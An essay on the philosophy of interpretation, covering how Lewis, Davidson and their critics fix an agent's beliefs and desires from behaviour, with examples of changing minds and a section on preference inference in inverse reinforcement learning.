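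Lewis and Davidson both admired Ethan Bolker's theorem for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the version behind the formula for D(p). The theorem starts from a ranking of propositions by how much the agent would like each to be true. The ranking must be complete and consistent, and it must always be possible to divide a proposition into more specific ones. If p and q can't both be true, "p or q" must rank between them, as an average would.

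Another condition lets us compare probabilities. Suppose Karl ranks p and q level, and prefers some r that is incompatible with both. The value of "p or r" is a weighted average of the values of p and r, and the more probable p is, the less r raises that average. So if "p or r" and "q or r" are also level, p and q must be equally probable. The condition is that the result is the same for every such r. Given these conditions, there is always a P and a U that reproduce the ranking.

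However, there is usually more than one such pair. Suppose Karl is waiting to hear about his job, and the news will be promotion, no change or the sack. On a gloomy reading, his probabilities for these outcomes are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, in that order, and his utilities are 4, 0 and −2. On a hopeful reading, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the utilities are 2, 0 and −4. "Promotion or no change" is worth 2 on the gloomy reading and about 1.3 on the hopeful one, "no change or the sack" is worth about −1.3 and −2, and "promotion or the sack" is worth 0 on both. Both readings rank every proposition we can build from these outcomes in the same order. Yet Karl thinks the sack is twice as likely as promotion on the gloomy reading and half as likely on the hopeful one.

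The general recipe is short. Set the zero of utility so that the average over all worlds is 0, and choose a number c for which 1 + cU(w) is positive in every world. Then let

P′(w) = P(w) × (1 + cU(w)) and U′(w) = U(w) ÷ (1 + cU(w)).

In the example c is 0.25. The new probabilities add up to 1 because the utilities average 0. Each world's probability multiplied by its utility is the same as before. The new value of any proposition is D(p) ÷ (1 + cD(p)), which rises with D(p), so the ranking never changes. Apart from changes of zero and unit, the theorem allows only these alternatives. The same calculation works after any evidence, so we can't distinguish the two Karls by watching them change their minds.

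Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use this as an objection to interpretationism. In their example, someone compares a successful career and snow in London with a successful career and snow in Copenhagen. They argue that her preferences don't settle which she thinks more likely, and that the same goes for almost any two logically independent propositions, unless she is nearly certain they are false or almost indifferent to them. This claim is too broad. The recipe multiplies a proposition's probability by 1 + cD(p), so two propositions that she likes equally well get the same multiplier, and all the readings agree about which is more likely. Their example is such a case if she doesn't care about the snow. But their objection is sound where she likes one proposition much better than another, as Karl does with promotion and the sack.

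If there were no limit to how good or bad an agent found worlds, only c = 0 would keep every multiplier positive, so there would be only one reading. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that anyone's desires are like that, and it would be strange if only people with such desires could have definite beliefs.

Lewis's swaps are a different kind of rival. The gloomy and hopeful Karls agree on the ranking of every proposition, but the Karl who hopes for the theft disagrees with the ordinary Karl about whether the nephew's recovery would be good. The theorem would exclude the Karl who hopes for the theft if we knew how Karl ranked that proposition, but we don't learn that from evidence and behaviour.

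### A trilemma, and what Lewis needed

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter who relies on representation theorems faces a trilemma. Jeffrey's theory places only weak conditions on Karl but leaves many of his beliefs undetermined. A stricter theory determines them, but ordinary people don't meet its conditions. The interpreter could instead start with more information about Karl, but one who knows only the physical facts doesn't have it.

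Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example of a stricter theory is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. Savage treated an act as a rule that gives a consequence for each state the world might be in, and he required preferences among all such rules. These include constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later showed that two constant acts are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two are too many. Suppose someone believes that a meteorite might soon kill everybody. She would need preferences about an act with the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lasts another 200,000 years, and no such act seems possible. Elliott replies that constant acts are more plausible for someone who cares about only two or three things, but he agrees that Savage's requirement is a problem because most people care about many more.

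Other theorists have tried giving the interpreter more information. James Joyce adds a ranking of propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are, but that ranking is part of what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditionals. We can offer a diner chicken with white wine or beef with beer and see which she picks, but no choice we could offer her would show whether she would rather it were true that if there is chicken there is white wine, or that if there is beef there is beer.

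In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott argues that none of this counts against Lewis, who never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires. Lewis did say in a 1993 letter that his ideas came partly from the attempt to recover probabilities and utilities from choices between gambles. But he analysed belief and desire through common-sense psychology, which doesn't claim that preferences alone determine them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think he needed the theorem to get started, because an interpreter can't judge whether Karl's beliefs are reasonable before knowing what his evidence is and what he believed to begin with. Elliott answers that Lewis worked out all of these together, each limiting the others.

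He also thinks that we can learn even less from Karl's behaviour than Lewis's argument implies, because the problem on the cycle path is general. When we take away some of Karl's options, he learns a particular stream of sights and sounds, never just that he will do one of the remaining things. So we can't recover his full ranking even of his own possible actions, and the theorems need that ranking as their starting point.

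Elliott seems right about Lewis, but he concedes in his reply that choices and evidence don't settle what Karl wants. That leaves the further constraints, charity and naturalness, to settle it. In the nephew case this is easy, because hardly anyone would accept a Karl who hopes for the theft. It is harder to rule out either the gloomy or the hopeful reading if Karl's evidence about the firm is evenly balanced, because neither makes him unreasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that naturalness can't decide between readings like these, which give him attitudes to the same propositions and differ only in the numbers.

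### Inferring preferences by machine

A version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a reward function, which corresponds to U, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. Since people make mistakes, the planner may be a poor one. We observe only the behaviour that the two produce together, and any reward function would produce that same behaviour when paired with some planner.

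Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest combination would probably lead us away from the true account of a person, because an account with real desires and real biases is probably more complicated than some absurd ones. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would generate a combination, and found that some absurd combinations are about as simple as any can be. For example, Karl might be a perfect planner whose only reward is for doing exactly what he does, or he might want nothing and behave as he does regardless. We can also reverse a sensible account of him, so that he wants the opposite and always picks the worst means. These rivals alter how rational Karl is, whereas Lewis's swaps keep him rational and alter his beliefs and desires. An interpreter who allows for human error has to exclude both kinds.

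Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), studied agents that choose partly at random but favor better actions. They proved that if we know how such an agent plans, we can recover its reward, up to an added constant, by watching it pursue that reward in two sufficiently different environments. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2024 that being slightly wrong about how an agent plans can lead to very large errors about what it wants.

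The proof by Cao and his colleagues also assumes that the agent can tell which state it is in. Lewis's swaps move utility between worlds that Karl could never tell apart, so watching him in more places would not reveal whether he wanted his nephew to live.

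## Charity and reasonableness

The assignment on which Karl hopes for the theft passes every test of fit, but it is implausible, because people who post medicine to their nephews do not usually want it stolen. Anyone who rejects it for that reason relies on charity, the family of rules that favour assignments on which the agent is reasonable or largely right. A reasonable person can be badly wrong, and when someone has changed their mind, it matters whether an interpreter looks for reasonableness or for truth.

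### Davidson's method

In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) used charity for a harder task than Lewis did, because he relied on it to settle the meanings of a speaker's words together with her beliefs and desires. His 1980 essay explaining the method starts from a weakness in experiments on choice. The experimenter assumes that the subject understands the descriptions of the options as he meant them. To avoid this assumption, Davidson used a single attitude as his evidence, that of preferring one sentence to be true rather than another. We might learn that a speaker would rather "Blorp" were true than "Glim" without knowing what either sentence means.

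The interpreter first looks for the speaker's expression for "not both", since we can define "not", "and" and "or" in terms of it. A tautology such as "s or not s" is true whatever happens, so its value is the average of the values of s and not-s, weighted by their probabilities. Therefore s and not-s can't both be better than a tautology or both be worse. Suppose the speaker has an expression, \*, that joins two sentences. If \* means "not both", then s \* s means "not both s and s", which is just "not s", and s \* (s \* s) is a tautology. So the interpreter checks that the speaker never ranks s and s \* s both above s \* (s \* s) or both below it.

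Davidson had tried two other expressions before this one. Rabinowicz recounts in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* that in Oslo in 1979 Davidson proposed to start with "either p or q, but not both". He assumed that someone who prefers p to q will rank this compound no higher than p and no lower than q. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger showed him that this is false. Suppose Karl is about to win one of three equally likely prizes in a raffle: a pen, worth 0 to him, a clock, worth 2, or a bicycle, worth 3. "I win the pen or the clock" is worth 1, and "I win the pen or the bicycle" is worth 1.5. If exactly one of these sentences is true, he has won the clock or the bicycle, so the compound is worth 2.5, more than either sentence.

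Kanger then helped Davidson with the version based on "not both". Rabinowicz argues that an expression meaning "it is improbable that both" could still pass the test. The test also presupposes that the speaker's preferences follow expected utility, which the interpreter can't check until he has identified her "not" and "or". Rabinowicz thinks Davidson could answer both objections by adopting the hypothesis provisionally and seeing whether the rest of the interpretation works.

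Next, the interpreter turns the ranking of sentences into numbers, using the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem. If we set the value of a tautology at 0 and write des(s) for how desirable the speaker finds the truth of s, then

prob(s) = 1 ÷ (1 − des(s) ÷ des(not-s)).

If "Blorp" is worth 3 to her and its negation is worth −1, she gives "Blorp" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or a quarter. The interpreter now knows how likely she thinks "Blorp" is to be true and how much she would like it to be true, but not what it means.

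Rabinowicz raises a more serious objection. The theorem requires that we can always divide propositions further, and that for any collection of propositions, even an infinite one, there is a single proposition exactly as strong as all of them together. He proves that no countable set of propositions can meet both requirements, and a language has only countably many sentences. So Davidson cannot simply replace Jeffrey's propositions with sentences. He was willing to accept imprecise results, but he never showed that an approximate version of the theorem would hold for a language of realistic size.

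Finally, the interpreter assigns meanings by looking at what changes the speaker's probabilities. If she gives "The coffee is ready" a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, he can tentatively take the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. For sentences further from observation, he looks at what she counts as evidence for them. If accepting a sentence that seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof raises her probability for a second sentence, the second may mean that it is raining.

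This stage depends on charity, because the interpreter has to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs about her surroundings are true. Otherwise her sentence might mean that the coffee is cold, and she might be wrong about it every morning. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, distinguishes this assumption, which Davidson called correspondence, from coherence, the assumption that the speaker's attitudes hang together rationally. He thinks we can defend coherence by reflecting on what an agent is, since we stop regarding something as an agent when we find too little reason in what it does. Correspondence is harder to defend. Davidson argued that language is a public means of communication, so public evidence must be enough to interpret any speaker. Ludwig replies that language would be public enough if people with similar beliefs about their surroundings, who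 could express similar things, could understand one another, so it doesn't follow from language being public that anyone could interpret any speaker.

### Belief, desire or the meaning of a word

Suppose we are using this method on Ruth. For years she has wanted the sentence "There is coffee in the pot" to be true in the mornings, and then she begins to want it to be false. She may no longer like coffee, which would be a change in desire. She may like it as much as ever but now believe that it gives her headaches, which would be a change in belief. Or her household may have switched to chicory, which she can't stand, and she may now call that "coffee", which would be a change in what the word means.

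Evidence can favour one of these explanations. If she gives the sentence a high probability when there is chicory in the pot, that suggests a change of meaning. If a doctor's reassurance about the headaches restores her old preference, her beliefs had changed, as with Karl and the gin. But no observation tests one explanation in isolation, because her preferences depend on her beliefs, her desires and the meanings of her words together. An interpreter can maintain that she still means coffee by "coffee" if he also says that she mistakes chicory for coffee every morning.

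Davidson accepted that some slack of this kind would always remain. Within limits, we can change the meanings we give to someone's words if we make compensating changes in the beliefs we attribute to her. He thought this no more troublesome than being able to weigh something in either grams or ounces.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Grams and ounces always agree about which of two stones is heavier, but the gloomy and hopeful readings of Karl disagreed about whether he thought promotion or the sack more likely, and our two readings of Ruth disagree about whether she still wants coffee in the pot. Davidson could answer that Ruth wants coffee only relative to a reading of her words, just as a stone weighs 28 only relative to a unit, and that each reading as a whole accounts for everything she does. This answer is reasonable if we want to explain what Ruth does at breakfast. It is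 less satisfying if we want to know her desires in particular, because the rival readings describe them differently.

### What we would have believed in Karl's place

How much of an interpretation remains undetermined depends on what charity requires. Lewis considered a crude version, which attributes our own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever the other constraints allow. He quoted Davidson, whose interpreter hopes to find "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. But Karl's life has differed from ours, so Lewis thought it would be more charitable to attribute to him the mistakes that we would have made, or should have made, with his evidence and training.

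Richard Grandy had made a similar proposal, the principle of humanity, in his 1973 article *Reference, Meaning and Belief*. An interpreter who follows it tries to make the connections between the speaker's beliefs, her desires and the world as much like our own as possible. Grandy imagines that Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who is not a philosopher. The only man at the party with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. Grandy's interpreter takes Paul to be talking about the man he can see, and to be wrong about him, since anyone would have made the same mistake about the glass. An interpreter who wanted Paul to be right would instead take him to be talking about the man in the garden.

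Lewis's version is more exact. It requires a single inductive method (a way of getting from evidence to beliefs) that would lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and roughly to Karl's given his. It also requires a single system of basic values that would give roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. So if Karl wants something that we don't, we first look for a difference in his beliefs, then try to trace it to a difference in his evidence. Lewis said "roughly" because training can also affect people's inductive methods and basic values. Common sense doesn't tell us exactly how, so he left training out of the principle and advised against applying the principle too strictly.

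This gives us a reason, independent of fit, to expect basic desires to survive a change of belief. If different people have much the same basic values, each person's basic values presumably also stay much the same from year to year.

Davidson allowed for explicable error, but according to Rabinowicz he was less ready than Quine to excuse false beliefs by imagining himself in the speaker's situation. In a 1985 passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Davidson advises the interpreter to look for beliefs that are mostly true, and for needs and values that the interpreter shares or can imagine sharing if he had had the agent's history. Davidson's interpreter therefore uses the agent's history mainly to explain her values, whereas Lewis's uses it mainly to explain her beliefs.

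### Losing faith

Agnes grew up in a village where everyone she trusted believed in God. For twenty years she has prayed every night, given a tenth of her wages to the church and spent her Sundays sitting with the sick. In her forties, after much reading, she decides that there is no God. She stops praying and giving money to the church, but she keeps sitting with the sick.

An atheist who interprets Agnes by the crude rule, so that she comes out right as often as possible, has a reason to reinterpret her early talk of God. If she meant something like the love that people show one another, then much of what she said in church was true. To make her right later on as well, he has to say that she has started to use "God" for a supernatural person. A believer who follows the same rule will say that the young Agnes meant by "God" what he means and was right, and that the older Agnes is denying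 only the old man in the clouds of her childhood picture books. Both interpreters treat her loss of faith as a change of vocabulary, which hardly explains why she stopped praying.

Davidson's considered view was that agreement matters most on general laws and on what everyone can observe, and less on what is hidden or inferred. He could therefore allow that Agnes was wrong about God either before or after the change, and work out what she meant from what she counted as evidence.

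The principle of humanity gives a clearer result. Someone who had heard about God from everyone they trusted, and had seen people they admired act on that belief, would believe what she said she believed. The atheist and the believer can agree on this because they are no longer asking whether she was right. They can also agree that her reading later changed that belief, and that this is why she stopped praying.

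But it is still unclear what she wanted for its own sake all those years. Here are four possibilities.

| Basic desire | What she would do after losing her faith |
|---|---|
| To do what God wants | Stop praying and giving, and have no reason left to sit with the sick |
| A place in heaven | The same |
| Her neighbours' welfare | Stop praying for them, perhaps give her money to a hospital, and go on sitting with the sick |
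| To belong to her congregation | Carry on with all three, if that was the price of belonging |

All four fit what she did while she believed, but only her neighbours' welfare fits what she did afterwards. So an interpreter who wants one U for her whole life will say that she cared about her neighbours all along, and that her desires to pray and obey were derived ones, which ended when she lost the belief they depended on.

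Suppose that at thirty she had said, sincerely, that she sat with the sick only because God commanded it and would otherwise stay at home. Perhaps she was wrong about herself, or perhaps she did want only to obey God, and twenty years at bedsides gradually taught her to care about the sick. Lewis's and Davidson's principles favor different answers. Lewis's interpreter starts from basic values he takes everyone to share, and Lewis's principle does not take training into account, so the interpreter will say that she was wrong about herself. Davidson's interpreter can imagine coming to care about sick people after twenty years with them, so he is freer to say that she acquired a new basic desire.

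We could test this by asking what she would have done at thirty if her priest had told her that God wished a certain sick man to be left alone. If she would have stayed away without being troubled by it, she probably cared about obedience for its own sake, and her concern for the sick is new. If she would have visited him in secret, that concern is not new. The test is about her dispositions, so the answer needn't depend on the interpreter's own values. She might also have been unable to decide, in which case there may be no fact about which desire was basic.

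People seldom lose their faith all at once. Agnes may sincerely deny that God exists and still cross herself in a storm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson explained such conflicts by supposing that the mind has weakly separated parts. An attitude in one part can cause something in another without being a reason for it. Similarly, if I grow a flower to get you into my garden, my wish can cause you to long to see the flower, but it isn't your reason for longing to see it. On this view, a remnant of Agnes's old belief causes her to cross herself without being one of her reasons for doing so. Davidson needed the partition because he thought that nobody could be interpreted as mostly irrational, so he had to explain how a largely rational mind could be irrational in places.

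### One reasonable response to evidence, or several

Humanity depends on there being something that it would be reasonable to believe with Agnes's history. Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, ask whether the same evidence can make more than one set of beliefs reasonable. Philosophers who think it can are permissivists, and those who think it can't believe in uniqueness. Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that either answer causes trouble for the view that the correct assignment is the one on which Karl is most rational. (They limit the argument to attitudes that a creature could have without language.)

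Suppose first that reason is permissive. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. One possible Karl believes that the next will be green too. Another, with the same evidence, is more cautious and doesn't commit himself, and both are reasonable. Both go looking for the next emerald, the bold Karl because he loves green ones and the cautious Karl partly because he also loves blue ones and thinks it might be blue. Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest that their other dispositions to act could be the same as well. If so, the two Karls have different beliefs, and neither their evidence nor their dispositions to act account for the difference.

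If the two Karls want the same things equally strongly, their dispositions probably can't all be the same. We could offer each a choice between a reward he gets only if the emerald is green and a slightly smaller one he gets in any case. If we choose the right amounts, the bold Karl will take the first and the cautious Karl the second. But Buchanan and Dogramaci have another argument, which doesn't require the two to share their desires. Whatever Karl does, and whichever of the permitted beliefs we attribute to him, we can find desires that make his conduct sensible. They seem right about this. We did the same thing when we explained Karl's refusal of the glass by a dread of petrol.

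Some defenders of the view place further limits on desire. Pautz thinks that being in pain makes it rational to want the pain to stop, and Williams thinks that practical rationality includes some moral requirements. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that neither limit concerns the colour of emeralds, and that a perfectly rational person may have any desires about their colour.

Now suppose that reason allows only one response to a given body of evidence. Karl's evidence settles what he would believe if he were perfectly rational, and we can attribute those beliefs to him. We then attribute to him whatever desires make what he does the best thing to do. He comes out perfectly rational, and so, with few exceptions, does everyone else. Lewis thought that some basic desires make no sense, such as a craving for a saucer of mud, but Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt that there are enough such desires to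 account for ordinary human irrationality.

A small change to Agnes's story shows the dilemma. Suppose she did no reading, met no new evidence, and found at the end of a hard winter that she no longer believed in God. If only one response to her evidence is reasonable, and we interpret her as being as rational as possible, her beliefs can't have changed. An interpreter would have to say that she still believes in God but has stopped wanting to please him. That is surely the wrong account of many people who lose their faith. If belief and disbelief are both reasonable, the interpreter may say either that she stopped believing or that she stopped wanting to please him, and her evidence doesn't favour either account.

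Elliott replies that Lewis never held the view under attack. The common-sense theory that Lewis relied on requires people to be only roughly rational, so an interpreter can portray someone as too rational, and Lewis warned against doing so. Everybody knows that people can lose their faith out of grief or exhaustion, so an interpreter can say this about Agnes without any new evidence to point to. This is a good reply to the half of the dilemma on which everyone is interpreted as a paragon of rationality.

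The principle of charity leaves open how much irrationality to allow. Thagard and Nisbett distinguish at least five strengths of charity. The mildest is only a warning not to assume in advance that people are irrational. A stronger one forbids calling them irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing.

Ludwig discusses an experiment in which psychologists show people four cards, marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They ask which cards one must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. The answer is E and 4, but many people choose E and 5. An interpreter could say that they reason badly. He could also say that they took the instruction to mean that odd numbers have vowels behind them as well, as people often do with "if", which would explain why they chose the 5. They would still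 have been wrong to ignore the 4, perhaps because they weren't paying attention. A charitable interpreter can find this error, but only because so much else that these people do makes sense.

Elliott's reply helps less if reason is permissive. The best option for a follower of Lewis is then to appeal to inner states, as Lewis did with the defective calculator. Of two people with the same evidence and conduct, one might be in a state that, in human beings, usually goes with disbelief, and the other in a state that usually goes with indifference. If so, the first has lost her faith and the second has lost interest. If their inner states don't differ in this way, the follower of Lewis has to say there is no fact about which of them has stopped believing. Buchanan and Dogramaci reject this, because they think the bold and cautious Karls are two distinct possibilities. Indeterminacy seems easy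 to accept when the question is a slight difference in confidence about an emerald, but harder to accept when the question is whether someone has stopped believing in God.

### Can charity fail?

Adrian Piper thinks that Lewis's principles exclude too little. Lewis's principle of rationalization requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper objects that this principle and the principle of charity are "trivially confirmed by any and all instances of Karl's behavior". If Karl helps a stranger, we can say he wanted to help, and if he robs one, that he wanted the money. If his action makes no sense, we can suppose it served some further desire. Piper adds that we have to explain our own conduct in the same way, by attributing to ourselves final desires that we may know nothing about. Karl's behaviour therefore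 can't correct our theory of him, because we accept it as evidence only after interpreting it to suit the theory.

Piper is right about rationalization when we apply it by itself to one action at a time, because some desire will always fit. Even a stone behaves as it would if it wanted only to lie still. But an assignment of beliefs and desires that covers a whole life can be refuted. If Agnes wanted only a place in heaven, she would leave the sick once she stopped believing in heaven, and she doesn't. We could save this reading by giving her a new desire at the moment she loses her belief, but that goes against the presumption that basic desires carry over from earlier times. Lewis also thought it was an empirical claim, though an extremely well-confirmed one, that human beings have any beliefs and desires. Someone might turn out to have none, because no assignment came close enough to satisfying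 the principles of interpretation.

The more troubling part of Piper's objection is that an interpreter who asks what we would want in Karl's place has already assumed that Karl is basically like us. This assumption is comforting, and better than regarding strangers as incomprehensible, but it hides real differences between Karl's motives and ours, so we can't understand why we keep misunderstanding him. Piper doubts that people in general share a set of basic values, and suggests that charity works mainly within small, insulated communities.

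This suspicion applies to the interpretation that Agnes cared about her neighbours all along. A secular interpreter will find it attractive partly because he cares about his neighbours and doesn't care about obeying God. He has turned her devotion into an indirect form of something he already approves of. If she had said at thirty that serving God was the point of her life, he should have a better reason for disbelieving her than that he wouldn't feel that way himself.

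Lewis anticipated part of this objection. He imagined someone complaining that what Karl ought to believe and want is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply about reasoning, since we can judge what evidence supports only by our own best standards. It is weaker for basic desires, because I can recognise that someone wants, for its own sake, a thing I don't care about, without thinking either of us mistaken. So an interpreter should use his own tastes only where nothing else is available, and should give them up when there is a test like the priest's instruction.

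This matches the order in which Elliott thinks Lewis meant the constraints to apply. Fit comes first, and the principles of humanity mainly break ties between assignments that fit equally well. These principles include limits on what people can want for its own sake, on which hypotheses they find plausible before they have any evidence, and on the contents of their beliefs and desires. So charity can't override what Agnes would have done if her priest had told her to stay away, but it does exclude the interpretation on which Karl hopes for the theft.

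### Others of his kind

If the interpreter's own values are a poor guide to Karl's, the values of people like Karl may be a better one. Lewis had already corrected his theory in this direction in *Philosophical Papers* (1983), where he interpreted Karl's states, like those of the defective calculator, by what they do in others of the same kind. But Karl belongs to many kinds, and Lewis admitted that it may be unclear which to use.

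Agnes belongs to humanity, to her village and to the class of people who have lost their faith. Suppose that the state that makes her visit the sick on Sundays is, in most people, a concern for the sick. Suppose also that in her village, where religious training has been strict, most people in that state would abandon the sick at once if they thought God wished it. Then she cared about the sick if we compare her with humanity, but wanted to obey God if we compare her with her village.

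Lewis regarded this as one more source of indeterminacy and suggested two ways of talking about someone in this position. Cautiously, we may attribute to her only what all the best schemes agree on, which here is a desire to sit with the sick, held for reasons that the facts don't determine. More daringly, we may attribute to her everything that any of the best schemes assigns, so that she wanted to obey God and also cared about the sick for their own sake. The cautious way seems better, because the daring one makes Agnes sound as if she had two motives, when each scheme assigns her only one.

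Lewis also noted that human beings might turn out to differ so much in their internal workings that Karl's kind contained only Karl and possible versions of him. He didn't want to adopt this as a principle, but he was prepared to accept it if the facts required it. We would then have only such a being's own dispositions to go by.

The question of whose standards count is hardest to answer for a Martian. In 1974 Lewis wrote of a system of basic values common to Karl and to us, but Karl is human, and Elliott thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires. We would then need to know what is normal for a Martian. To find out, we would have to interpret Martians in general, and the swaps that produced a perverse reading of Karl would also produce perverse readings of Martians. With people, we can reject the perverse readings because we have some idea what people are like,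 partly from our own case. Ludwig suggests relying on this kind of knowledge if Davidson's defence of correspondence fails, since the people we want to interpret belong to our own species and live in similar surroundings. We can't rely on the same knowledge to interpret Martians, because they don't share our species or surroundings.

Some standards would still apply to Martians, because their states, like ours, would count as beliefs or desires only if they had the right causes and effects. But these standards don't restrict what Martians want. For all we know, they crave saucers of mud as we crave warmth. Only a constraint that doesn't depend on whose values are normal could rule out the stranger interpretations of them. Lewis thought he had one in the idea that some contents are more natural than others, whoever the thinker is.

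## Natural and gerrymandered objects of desire

Lewis introduced this constraint in 1983, right after his argument about swapping worlds. In his usage, a property is any class of things, actual or merely possible. All possible donkeys make up one property, and all possible donkeys plus the Eiffel Tower make up another. Lewis says that properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties, however dissimilar they are, so sharing properties doesn't show that two things are alike.

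Lewis treated a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, and natural properties affect what things cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Unit charge is perfectly natural, being metallic is less so, and belonging to a class made up of donkeys and a tower is hardly natural at all. Lewis called a content more eligible the more natural the properties it involves. When two contents fit an agent equally well, the more eligible one is the better interpretation, other things being equal. The less eligible one is often gerrymandered, like an electoral district with absurd borders.

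### Green, long life and addition

One of Lewis's examples comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. Karl's digging for emeralds fits both the belief that they are all green and the belief that they are all grue. Lewis's interpreter attributes the first belief to him.

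Desires can be gerrymandered too. Suppose Ada looks after her health, and we interpret her as wanting a long life. A perverse interpreter says that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. If Ada was born on a Tuesday and knows it, she would act the same way with either desire. The two desires would lead her to act differently only if she changed her mind about which day she was born. Suppose that at seventy she finds a certificate saying she was born on a Monday. On the perverse reading, she will begin to count weeks and try to make her life last an even number of them. If she would instead go on looking after her health as before, the perverse reading doesn't fit her.

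Sometimes an agent's dispositions don't settle what she intends, as in a puzzle that Saul Kripke developed from Wittgenstein. A pupil sees a plus sign and intends to add. Quadding is the same as adding for small numbers, but the answer is 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. If the pupil has never met a number that large, all her answers so far fit both adding and quadding. What she would do with a larger number may not settle which she intends either, since, as Lewis pointed out, she might put her homework aside and complain that the problems were too hard.

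The naive answer is that adding large numbers means going on in the same way as before, and quadding them doesn't. Lewis thought this was correct, but only if cases of adding really are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. Adding isn't perfectly natural, but he argued that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition has an extra "or".

He concluded that "Addition can win by default." A pupil whose state would fit either interpretation intends to add. She intends to quadd only if she says or thinks something that makes adding fit her less well. For example, she might decide to tease the philosophers by taking up quadding from tomorrow.

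Lewis thought that being the content of someone's desire consists partly in being eligible. So when Ada's state fits both desires, the default makes it true that she wants a long life. He didn't mean that human beings happen to be interested in natural properties, which we could find out to be false, or that an interpreter should boldly assume that they are.

### Desires with a date in them

Without such a rule, an interpreter can always deny that someone's basic desires have changed. The Karl who goes off gin refuses it even from sealed and tested bottles, so it is natural to say that his U has changed. But we could also say that he has always wanted to have gin until a certain evening and no gin afterwards. If some piece of evidence put him off, we can say that the desire switches when he gets that evidence instead of on a date. On this reading his basic desire has not changed, and he refuses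 gin now because the second part of that desire applies.

For any agent, we can construct a utility function U that fits their behaviour. Karl's U assigns 1 to every world in which he always does what he would do given his evidence, and 0 to every other world. As long as he thinks he may keep this up, each thing he does is the best thing he could do, because anything else would be certain to bring the value down to 0. He is then the perfect planner described two sections ago, and his U never changes, whatever he does. So if U can be as gerrymandered as we like, the claim that basic desires never change is true of every agent and excludes no behaviour. The same goes for the full principle of fit, on which a later state inherits its U from an earlier one.

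Simpler dated desires can be tested. Suppose the man who ignored his neighbours for years began to help them on 1 May. In April he refused a chemist's offer to deliver medicine to them in June for a small sum paid in advance. In June he gladly paid the same sum.

| Reading | Offer in April | Offer in June |
|---|---|---|
| His basic desires changed on 1 May | Refuses | Pays |
| He always wanted his neighbours to be well from 1 May onwards | Pays | Pays |
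| He always wanted them to be well from 1 May onwards through payments he makes after that date | Refuses | Pays |

The middle reading doesn't fit the man's behaviour, because he would have paid in April if he had already cared how his neighbours would be in June. The last reading fits, but only because the interpreter has added a clause. If the man had also refused in April to sign a promise to pay in June, the interpreter would have to add another. Each added clause restores the fit but makes the content of the desire less natural.

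Lewis's constraint applies to the contents of desires, and by that measure the first reading is simpler. It says that the man's basic desires changed on 1 May, but none of those desires is about 1 May. On the last reading, the date is part of what he wanted all along. If we were judging the simplicity of his whole biography, the two readings would be about equal, since the first also involves a date, along with two sets of basic desires. The first reading also leaves room for a cause. If a neighbour nursed him through a fever at the end of April, that could explain why he began to care, whereas on the last reading it was a coincidence that the fever came just before the date he had always had in mind.

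We can now decide when to stop presuming that U is inherited. If one plain U and a change of belief fit the agent, we need nothing more. For example, we have no reason to say that the Karl who smelt petrol wanted to drink from that bottle until it smelt odd. If no plain U fits the agent both before and after the change without attributing absurd beliefs, two plain U's in succession are usually a better interpretation than one dated U.

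A dated desire can still win if there is something positive in its favour. Suppose Karl tells us in January that he wants no gin in Lent. He arranges for a friend to collect his bottles on Ash Wednesday, and he turns down an invitation to a tasting in March. This would be hard to explain if in January he wanted gin in March. (He may want it only because he wants to keep Lent, in which case the dated desire is a derived one.)

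Some cases are also borderline. A girl wants to play all day, and at thirty she wants to work. Perhaps her basic desires changed, or perhaps she always wanted to live as people of her age do, which is a dated desire of a sort but not a very unnatural one. Lewis did not say how much an unnatural content should count against an interpretation compared with a change in values, so there may be no fact about which interpretation is right.

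### Natural by whose lights?

Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and examined before 2100, or green and not examined before then. To people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", our word "green" would seem contrived, because they would have to explain it as "grue if examined before 2100 and otherwise bleen". Any content can look plain in a vocabulary made for it, so we need a standard for saying which desires are gerrymandered. When an agent has revised its world model, that standard could be the old model, the new model or the world itself.

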